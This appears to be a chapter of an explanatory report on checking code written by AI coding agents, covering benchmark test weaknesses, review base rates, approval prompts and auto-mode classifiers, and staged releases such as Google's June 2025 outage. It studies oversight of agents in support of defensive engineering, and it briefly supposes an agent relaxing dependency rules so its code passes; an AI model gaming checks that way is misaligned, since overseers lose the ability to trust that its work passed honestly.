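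The SWE-bench Verified benchmark uses issues that developers of open-source projects have already fixed. It grades each patch with two sets of tests, according to Epoch AI, a research organization. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and should keep passing.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated whether patches that pass these tests are good enough to use. It asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes enter those projects, to review 296 patches by five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from people.

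The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

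The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection:

- the patch did not fix the issue or had bugs of its own
- it broke other code
- its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions

Claude Opus 4 had almost the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

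METR did not record how much harm each patch would have done, so these rejections don't measure catastrophic failure. A clumsy function and a bug that corrupts data would each count as one rejection. The issues were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, so a patch had little opportunity to introduce a bad data model.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed the patches without their usual automated checks and may have recognized some of the old human patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

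### When stronger tests overturn a pass

Some patches that pass SWE-bench's tests are still incorrect. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, drawn from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the stronger tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

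In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepted only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed that test but failed when the password was a number, because they did not convert the number to text.

Another weakness is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), it can therefore accept a patch that breaks something elsewhere in the project. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 of 877 passing patches failed. A team can avoid this problem by running all its tests.

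The researchers also generated tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and found 260 patches that behaved differently. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. The other 51 were unclear, often because nobody had specified what the program should do in that case.

Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues had to correct or remove their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to the developers' solution. OpenAI has also observed that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. Still, most of the rejections seem to have been justified. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 47 rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

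### Tests by the agent that wrote the code

In everyday work, a new feature often has no test yet, so the agent writes one. Suppose the shop's agent misreads "over $100" as "$100 or more". Its code charges $90 for a $100 order, and its test expects $90. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a real bug of this kind. A Java function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if the program stored them differently. The faulty version returned "false" for such a pair, and a model that saw this code wrote a test expecting "false". If a developer later corrected the function, this test would fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

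Across 11 models, 3.8% of the tests written from faulty code treated the bug as correct behavior, compared with 0.5% of those written from the corrected code. Of the tests written from faulty code, 3.0% could catch the bug, compared with 8.5% of those written from the corrected code.

Tests written separately from the code catch more faults. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for programs with known faults. When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When it worked only from the task description in a new conversation, they caught 25%. Coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, was above 95% with both methods, so it did not reveal the difference.

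Starting a new conversation is an easy improvement, but three-quarters of the faults still went unnoticed. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports a detection rate of at most about 30%, even when the models received a clear specification and inputs that triggered the fault. Newer models may do better. Konstantinou and colleagues mostly used small models and deliberately chose faults that were hard to detect.

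### Mistakes that independent programs share

A team could go further and have an agent from a different company write the tests. But programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, showed this in 1986. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They did not discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

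Most of the versions were very reliable, and 23 of them failed fewer than one test in 1,000. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed.

Some students had made the same mistake in geometry. They forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is 0. Knight and Leveson concluded that the specification had not caused the mistake.

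Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with different combinations of agent, model and programming language.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that passed the first 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Expected shared failures if versions were independent | About 126 | About 115 |
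| Actual shared failures | 1,255 | 429 |

Most of the agents' errors involved checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0), that circle has a radius of about 5, although a circle of radius 1 would contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in several companies' agents. An agent writing tests for another agent's program could easily make the same mistake.

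Independent versions were still useful. When Ron and colleagues combined them in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. Both experiments used one small, precisely specified program, so they don't show how often agents would share a mistake about architecture.

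### Property-based and mutation testing

A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every input, using a tool that generates many inputs to look for an exception. The shop's rule could be that the cart and the checkout always show the same price. If the tool picks order totals evenly between $0 and $500, one in ten falls between $100 and $150, where the two copies disagree. The chance that 100 random orders all miss this range is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

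The developer doesn't need to guess which orders will go wrong, but must think of the rule. A similar rule, that a cleanup job must never touch files outside its temporary folder, could protect against sudden destruction. The tool could run the job with empty variables and links to other folders. The test would not stop an agent from running a bad deletion command itself. Property-based testing can also reveal inconsistent behaviour caused by a poor design, but any design that currently behaves correctly will pass.

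Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool introduces small faults into the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. If the tool changes "over 100" to "100 or more" and every test still passes, the team knows that no test covers an order of exactly $100.

Mutation testing can find gaps that coverage misses. Yu and colleagues' first set of new tests exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198, and adding tests based on mutants raised it to 251. They had a language model write mutants that resembled plausible but wrong patches, which are harder to catch than simple changes of a symbol.

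For a cleanup job, a useful mutant would remove the safety check before a deletion. If no test fails, a later agent could remove the same check without anyone noticing. Such mutants should run in a sandbox, since they may delete real files. Mutation testing does little against architectural damage. If a patch puts the same pricing rule in both the cart and the checkout, thorough tests of the two modules could catch the mutants in each without revealing that the rule is duplicated.

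### Dependency rules and rehearsed migrations

A dependency rule specifies which modules may use which others, and a tool rejects code that breaks it. Of the methods discussed here, this one addresses architecture most directly. In the document editor Proof, agents added code that created competing versions of a document. A rule that only one module may write to the document database could have blocked some of that code as soon as it was added, but somebody would first have had to decide on that design.

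Dependency rules can miss copied code. The cart's copy of the pricing calculation doesn't use the checkout module, so it breaks no dependency rule. A rule that forbade the cart from using the checkout module might even encourage an agent to make the copy. The shop would do better to put the calculation in a pricing module that both can use, and to run a separate check for duplicated code. It should also stop agents from editing the dependency rules, because an agent might relax one to make its code pass.

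These rules offer limited protection against sudden destruction. They can keep test code from loading the production settings, for example, but they don't apply to commands that an agent runs in the shell.

When an agent changes a database, rehearsing the migration on a copy gives better protection. The team restores a recent backup to a separate database, runs the migration there and compares the data before and after. Before moving its addresses to a new table, the shop could use a rehearsal to check that every past order keeps the same delivery address. Real data includes awkward cases, such as customers who share an address, that a small test database may lack. The team can also time the migration and practise reversing it.

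The rehearsal must not have access to production, because an agent could give a tool the production address by mistake, as the Claude Opus 5 agent did. A separate password that works only on the copy would prevent that access.

A successful rehearsal shows that the data survives the change, but not that the new structure is good. Adding address columns to the orders table would have passed because it loses no data.

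### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input within a defined range. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

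Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them all because a small program called a proof checker verifies the steps. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. A person still has to decide whether the property being proved is the right one, and a model that helps write it can misunderstand the request just as it can when writing a test.

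The proofs cover 239 entry points, the small programs that feed inputs to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 MB on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This rules out a serious class of security holes, but a pricing program that charged every customer $0 or a cleanup program that deleted the wrong folder could also exit normally.

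Other properties would cover those failures. The shop could prove that the cart and the checkout give the same price for every order, and the proof would fail if someone changed only one copy. It could also prove that a cleanup job deletes nothing outside its temporary folder, if the mathematical model handles links between folders correctly. Neither proof would restrict the commands an agent runs while it works.

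Architectural damage is harder to rule out because the property that matters may depend on a feature nobody has planned yet. The shop's first version sent each parcel to the address on the order, and a proof of that would have been valid. The team didn't need another property, that editing an address leaves past orders unchanged, until it added the account page. An ordinary test of that property would have caught the overwriting before the shop lost any addresses.

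## Code review: what reviewers catch when serious faults are rare

A reviewer of the shop's account page could have asked whether editing an address changes past orders, which no test checked. Many teams require a review before they merge a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) into the main program. Reviewers catch plenty of faults, but a fault that occurs once in thousands of changes is much harder to catch because nearly everything they read is harmless.

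### What a list of changed lines hides

A pull request usually has a title, a description, test results and a diff, which shows the added and removed lines with a few unchanged lines around them. Suppose the shop keeps a folder of exported invoices for each customer, and an agent fixes an error that appears when a customer has no folder.

```
Shown in the diff:
    to find a customer's export folder:
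  -     if there is none, stop with an error
  +     if there is none, return an empty name

Not shown, because it did not change:
    every night, for each closed account:
        delete everything in "/exports/" + the folder's name
```

If a closed account has no folder, the nightly job now gets an empty folder name and deletes everything in "/exports/", including other customers' files. The reviewer could open the cleanup job, but nothing in the diff points to it. Nothing goes wrong until a customer without a folder closes an account.

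A diff also leaves out the designs the author did not choose. The pull request that put address columns in the shop's orders table would have been short and tidy. To object to it, a reviewer would have had to think of a separate addresses table.

AI reviewers have similar trouble. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pull requests that had introduced known bugs. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. In open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with only 23% in two large private codebases, where the AI reviewers did markedly worse.

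### One real flag in 112

Suppose one change in 10,000 would cause a catastrophe, and a reviewer flags 90% of the catastrophic changes and 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the result for a million changes.

| | Catastrophic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| All changes | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are real, or about 1 in 112. In general, if p is the share of changes that are catastrophic, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

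pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f).

When catastrophes are this rare, reducing false alarms increases the share of flags that are real far more than improving detection does. If a reviewer caught every catastrophe, 1 flag in 101 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that to 1 in 12.

The fifty developers from the earlier example, who make 10,000 changes in twenty working days, would get about five flags a day, and roughly one a month would be real. If checking a flag takes half an hour and costs $50, finding a real one costs about $5,600. That is cheap compared with losing a $500,000 database, so the team should check every flag. But after weeks of false alarms, reviewers may start dismissing flags unread, because any given flag is almost certainly false. If the team checks only one flag in five, it catches 18% of the catastrophes instead of 90%.

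Some flags take longer to check. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher recalls spending an hour checking an AI reviewer's comment that had seemed wrong but turned out to be right. People may not make that effort for a tool they distrust. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described early versions of a review bot as "super noisy" and expected people to ignore it.

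OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower detection rate for its code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms. It wants the reviewer to raise a finding only if

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A 1 in 112 chance of preventing a $500,000 loss has an expected benefit of about $4,460, so the flag is worth raising. At the same odds, a warning about a $50 bug has an expected benefit of 45 cents. The cost of a false alarm is the hardest term to estimate because it includes the risk that people will ignore the next warning.

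### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second reviewer, like a second agent checking the first one's work, helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If it misses exactly the same faulty changes, it catches nothing new, and its false alarms on changes the first didn't flag could mean that only about 1 flag in 220 marks a real fault.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had two Claude models review 90 agent-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Using stronger tests and a later recheck, they classed 55 of the patches as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium reasoning effort rejected 29 of these, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27. Both models accepted 21 of the wrong patches, compared with about 13 if their misses had been independent. Adding Haiku's review to Opus's would therefore have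 raised the number caught only from 29 to 34.

A person and an AI reviewer may catch more bugs together than either would alone. In the test by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, people and the agent found 82.1% of the bugs in the test, which leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet.

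The combined figure also assumes that people review as carefully as before. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. A team may therefore do better if the reviewer reads the change before seeing the AI's comments.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

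*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 known bugs to the pull requests that introduced them and had AI reviewers examine those requests. The table compares the results with those of the other two studies.

| Study | AI reviewer | Known faults caught | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% | 6% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 36% | 20% |
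| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 72% | Not tested |
| Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5.2, revising its own review | 33% | Not tested |
| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist | 8% | Not tested |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues counted a bug as caught if it appeared among the agent's top five comments, while Shen and colleagues required the reviewer to reject the patch. Models are also improving quickly. In Yang and colleagues' test, detection rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, about five months later. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in AI review. Two of the three people who wrote the Claude 5.5 study work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses it, and most of Yang's co-authors work for Microsoft, which sells coding tools.

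A team shouldn't judge a reviewer by how sensible its comments are. Pereira and colleagues rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool found only 8% of the known bugs.

The 55% for Opus may be too low. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failed test checked something that the original request may not have required. Only six patches clearly broke a requirement, and Opus at high effort accepted one of them. Across all models and settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch described the defect in their comments, so a team that read only the verdicts would have missed those warnings.

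The share of a reviewer's rejections that are correct depends on how common the fault is. About one in six Django patches that pass this benchmark's tests is wrong, and at that rate about two-thirds of Opus's rejections at medium effort would be correct. If the fault occurred in one change in 10,000, only about 1 in 1,100 of the same reviewer's rejections would be correct. The reviewer might detect catastrophic faults more reliably, since agents in the test by Yang and colleagues were better at finding severe bugs. But even if it caught every one, only about 1 rejection in 570 would be correct at the same false alarm rate.

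Human reviewers are still better than agents at catching maintainability problems. Yang and colleagues estimated that their odds of catching one were 2.7 times those of agents, and METR's maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests because their quality was poor. Human review may therefore be more useful against architectural damage than against a mistyped deletion command.

### How people review agents' work

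The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 agent-written pull requests from 116,211 code repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Many studies use a subset of 33,596 from more popular projects. OpenAI's Codex wrote about 65% of these and Claude Code only 459 (about 1.4%), according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). The data run only to mid-2025, so they mostly describe an early version of one agent.

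*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 61% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. This may have more to do with the projects than with the agents. In repositories where the dataset included pull requests from both people and agents, 71% of the agents' requests had a review, compared with 65% of the people's. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the requests in each group.

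About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% of human comments on people's pull requests. A reviewer could write such an instruction after a careful reading or a quick glance, and some reviewers read the code without commenting, so these records can't be used to measure how carefully people reviewed the code.

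Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret, because maintainers reject duplicates and abandoned work as well as faulty code. In projects with at least 500 stars, maintainers merged 61% of the 11,048 closed agent pull requests counted in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding that agents' pull requests are accepted less often than people's, but one study found clear agent failures in only 35.7% of rejections.

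That figure comes from the literature review in *Who Finishes the Job?* by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026). To study defects found after merging, they searched for later pull requests that corrected a merged change within 30 days, and used human annotators and a language model to confirm the link. Such a fix followed 3.7% of agents' merged changes and 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). A 30-day window is too short to reveal much architectural damage.

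Review can also weaken because there is more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only 50%. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

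After adjusting for size, AI-written changes at the company spent about 20% longer in review than other changes and drew slightly more comments. Reviewers scrutinized all changes less as the volume grew. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring about ordinary quality but not about rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 were catastrophic, the whole dataset would contain about 20 of them, too few to noticeably affect that share.

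An experiment at Microsoft also found no sign that an AI label makes reviewers less careful. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly varied labels for the author's seniority and AI use. The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings or the number of comments, although reviewers in earlier studies had been harsher on AI-assisted work. Labelling the author as senior raised the ratings, so agent-written code might get an easier review if a senior engineer submits it.

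The experiment does not show whether people miss more bugs in AI-written code. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues report opinions and comment counts, not how many bugs the engineers found. Four short reviews also can't reproduce the fatigue of reviewing agents' work all day.

### Approval prompts

Coding agents can also ask for approval before running a command. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them.

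Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what the study was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The testers were not working on their own projects, so real developers may be more careful. But many developers switch the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

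Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides whether each action may run. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and did not get worse during long sessions. The testers had refused six of the 116 it allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

A company promoting its own product produced these results, using commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic had earlier published a miss rate of 17% for real cases of overeager behaviour and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because auto mode did not check file edits.

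At the earlier rates, if one command in 10,000 is dangerous, about one in 49 blocks would be justified. That rate is more tolerable here than in human review, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task without interrupting anyone.

OpenAI reports that its equivalent, Auto-review, approves about 99% of the actions it examines, and that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. Neither figure measures how often Auto-review is wrong. OpenAI also tests the system on artificial dangerous cases, because its ordinary internal traffic contains too few real ones.

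Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This review may work better if people are rarely asked for it. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Plans give users more to disagree with, but users may also read plans more carefully.

### Reviewing by consequence

A team could therefore save close human review for changes that could do the most harm, and rely on tests and AI review for the rest. Four kinds of change are good candidates:

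- **Migrations** can destroy data that restoring the old code won't bring back.
- **Permissions** determine the blast radius of later mistakes.
- **Public interfaces** are hard to change once customers' programs rely on them.
- **New dependencies** bring in outside code and become harder to remove as the team builds on them.

Suppose these make up 2% of a million changes but include 80 of the 100 catastrophes. A reviewer with the same error rates as before would catch 72 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, so more than a quarter of the flags would be real. Reviewing every change would catch 90, but only if people kept checking flags despite about 10,000 false alarms.

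The team would also have more time for each review. If the fifty developers have a combined 200 hours a month for reviews, they can spend 72 seconds on each of their 10,000 changes, or an hour on each of the 200 most consequential. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Amazon's reported two-review rule for systems that affect shoppers also sorted changes by what they could break.

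But someone must first identify the consequential changes. Software can spot many of them by location, because migrations, access policies and lists of dependencies usually have their own files. It would have flagged the shop's address columns as a migration, but not the change to the export folder, which altered one line of ordinary code. If the sorting rules caught only half of the catastrophic changes, close review would stop at most 45 of the 100.

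There is no obvious warning sign for the rest either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' merged changes that later needed a fix with those that did not, and found almost no difference in the information available at the time of merging. However, within a repository, changes with many more commits (separately saved steps) were more likely to need a fix. The faults in the study were mostly ordinary bugs, but catastrophic changes may be no easier to recognize.

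An AI model could help with the sorting. Even if it wrongly sent another 2% of changes for close review, the workload would double but remain manageable. But it could still overlook the export-folder change for the same reason a person would. The team could also closely review a random 1% of the remaining changes. In a million changes, that sample would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing a catastrophe, but reviewers could find other changes in it that the rules should have sent for close review.

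The team can limit the damage from changes that still get through review by adding checks to the code that can do harm. If the nightly job stopped whenever it received an empty folder name, the export-folder change would delete nothing, even if no reviewer had understood the risk.

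## Staged deployment: the Google Cloud outage of June 2025 and the limits of gradual release

Staged deployment means releasing a change to a small share of users or machines and widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. This usually limits the damage from faults that tests and reviewers miss. Google released a change region by region in May 2025, but two weeks later it caused a worldwide outage.

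### How a staged release works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, calls the small first group the canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. The machines that keep the old version are the control. A release might go like this:

1. The team installs the new version on machines that serve 1% of customers.
2. Software compares the canary's error rate and response times with those of the control over the same period.
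3. If the canary does clearly worse, the software halts the release and returns those customers to the old version. This is a rollback.
4. If the two versions do about equally well, the team widens the release to 10% of customers, then 50%, then all of them, and repeats the comparison each time.

If a new version (the canary) fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, it causes 1% of all requests to fail. Someone watching the total might mistake that 1% for ordinary errors, so Google recommends measuring the two versions separately. Comparing the canary with the previous day's service is less reliable than comparing versions running at the same time, because demand changes with the hour and the day.

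*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That is a large share for one safeguard, but three-quarters of incidents would still occur.

A feature flag gives finer control. It is a setting that a program checks while running to decide whether to use new code. The team can install the code everywhere with the flag off, then turn the flag on for its own staff, one region or a few customers. If something goes wrong, the team can turn the flag off and keep the release's other changes, without reinstalling the old version.

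Flags can cause failures too. On 19 May 2025, a configuration change at Google mistakenly disabled one, and customers had trouble creating virtual machines in two regions for almost nine hours, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025).

### The chance of seeing a rare fault

The earlier formula for at least one catastrophic failure also works for requests. If q is the chance that a request triggers a fault, and m is the number of requests the new version handles, the chance that the fault appears at least once is

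1 − (1 − q)^m.

The table shows the result for a service with 10 million requests a day and a fault that strikes one request in a million.

| Share on the new version | Requests a day | Chance of the fault appearing in one day | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9.5% | 30 days |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 63% | 3 days |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 7 hours |

A team that watches a 1% release for a day and then widens it will therefore usually miss this fault. In every row, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3 million requests, which produce three failures on average. A small first group spreads the failures over a longer time, so the team can react before many more occur, but revealing a rare fault still takes just as many failures. The extra time helps if each failure harms one customer, but hardly helps if a single failure deletes the whole database.

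The fault must also be noticeable when it appears. If one request in 10,000 fails for ordinary reasons, the 1% group has about ten errors on a normal day, and an eleventh would not stand out. A request that deletes the wrong customer's files may not count as an error, because the program ran as written.

Coding agents also leave less time to watch each change. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. Anthropic merged over 30,000 code changes a day in September 2026, up from about 2,500 in May, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026). If all of those changes were to one service and were canaried one at a time, each canary could last less than three seconds on average.

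Large companies can run separate trials for separate services, but they still have to bundle changes. At that pace, an hourly release would contain 1,250 changes. If one change in 10,000 were catastrophic, about one release in nine would include at least one, and rolling it back would also remove more than a thousand harmless changes.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google did not attribute this outage to AI, and its incident report doesn't mention AI. Ventrata, a customer whose online checkout was affected, reproduces the report in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

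The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. On 29 May, Google added new quota checks and released them region by region. The new code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. Google has not published the code, but the fault amounted to this:

```
for each request:
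    read the policies that apply
    if a policy needs the new quota checks:    (never true during the release)
        use the values in its fields           (crash if a field is blank)
```

The release passed in every region because the last line never ran in any of them. In the detection formula, q was zero during the release, so the chance of seeing the fault was zero however many requests arrived. Releasing the code over two months would have made no difference unless somebody had added a policy that made that line run during that time.

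At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the change to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, and crashed again each time it restarted. Google's status page (2025) lists problems with about 70 cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Drive and Google Meet. Servers that customers were already renting kept running. GitLab, which hosts code on Google Cloud, rated the outage "Severity 1" and recorded almost three hours of disruption (*Incident Review*, 2025).

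| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Google's engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| 25 minutes | A "red button" to turn off the faulty checks was ready |
| 40 minutes | The red button had reached every region, and smaller regions were recovering |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice, late because the outage had also taken down its status page |
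| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The last large region recovered |

The last region took so long to recover because many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed. Service Control lacked the usual remedy, which is to have each copy wait a random time before trying again and to lengthen the wait after each failure.

### Would a feature flag have prevented it?

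Google concludes in its report that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the fault did not appear in production until two weeks after the release. A flag would have exposed the fault only if someone had turned the flag on and then supplied a policy with a blank field.

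A flag could still have limited the damage if Google had enabled the checks in only one region by 12 June, because the bad policy would have crashed Service Control only there. But after two weeks without problems, Google might well have enabled them everywhere, and the outage would have been just as wide. Google already had the red button to switch the checks off, but the change took 40 minutes to reach every region.

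The more important gap was that Google released its code gradually but its data all at once. It promised to release such data in steps, with enough time to detect problems. It also promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default, to handle errors better and to add the random waiting times. Hochstein points out that corrective measures also have drawbacks. If policy changes reach regions at different times, the regions will briefly have different rules, which could itself cause an outage.

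Google also plans to have Service Control "fail open", so that it still accepts requests when one of its checks breaks. This is sensible for quotas, where the worst result is that a customer briefly uses too much, but it would be dangerous for a check on who may read a database.

A later outage was easier to detect. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter for Google's Gemini models enabled code that failed on certain requests. Customers were already sending those requests, so an automatic alert went off 17 minutes after the errors began, and a rollback and extra capacity restored the service in just under two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). A canary would have had a good chance of catching this fault, because ordinary traffic triggered it. Someone would have had to trigger the Service Control fault on purpose to find it, for example by sending incomplete policies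 to the first region before widening the release.

### Data that a rollback can't restore

The agent-written change to the shop's export folders would defeat a staged release for a similar reason. It does nothing harmful until a customer without a folder closes an account. The nightly cleanup job also works on storage that all customers share, so even if the shop released the new version to only 1% of customers, the first failure would delete everyone's exported files. Google's guide warns that a canary and its control often share data stores, so a bad canary can harm the control.

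Rolling back would restore the old code but not the deleted files, for which the shop would need a separate backup.

Staged releases also complicate database migrations, because the old and new versions of the software run side by side and each must be able to read what the other writes, as *Canary Release, and Experimentation* (2018) explains. If the shop replaced its address columns with an addresses table in one step, the new version might work for the first 1% of customers, but the old version would still query the deleted columns and fail for the other 99%.

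It is safer to add the new format first and remove the old one last. Each order could point to its own unchanging record in the new table.

| Step | What the shop does | How it can go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates the addresses table and keeps the old columns | Delete the empty table |
| 2 | Saves each new address in both places | Stop saving to the table |
| 3 | Copies the older addresses to the table and compares the two sets | Empty the table and copy again |
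| 4 | Reads from the table, for 1% of customers at first, and still saves to both | Turn off a flag |
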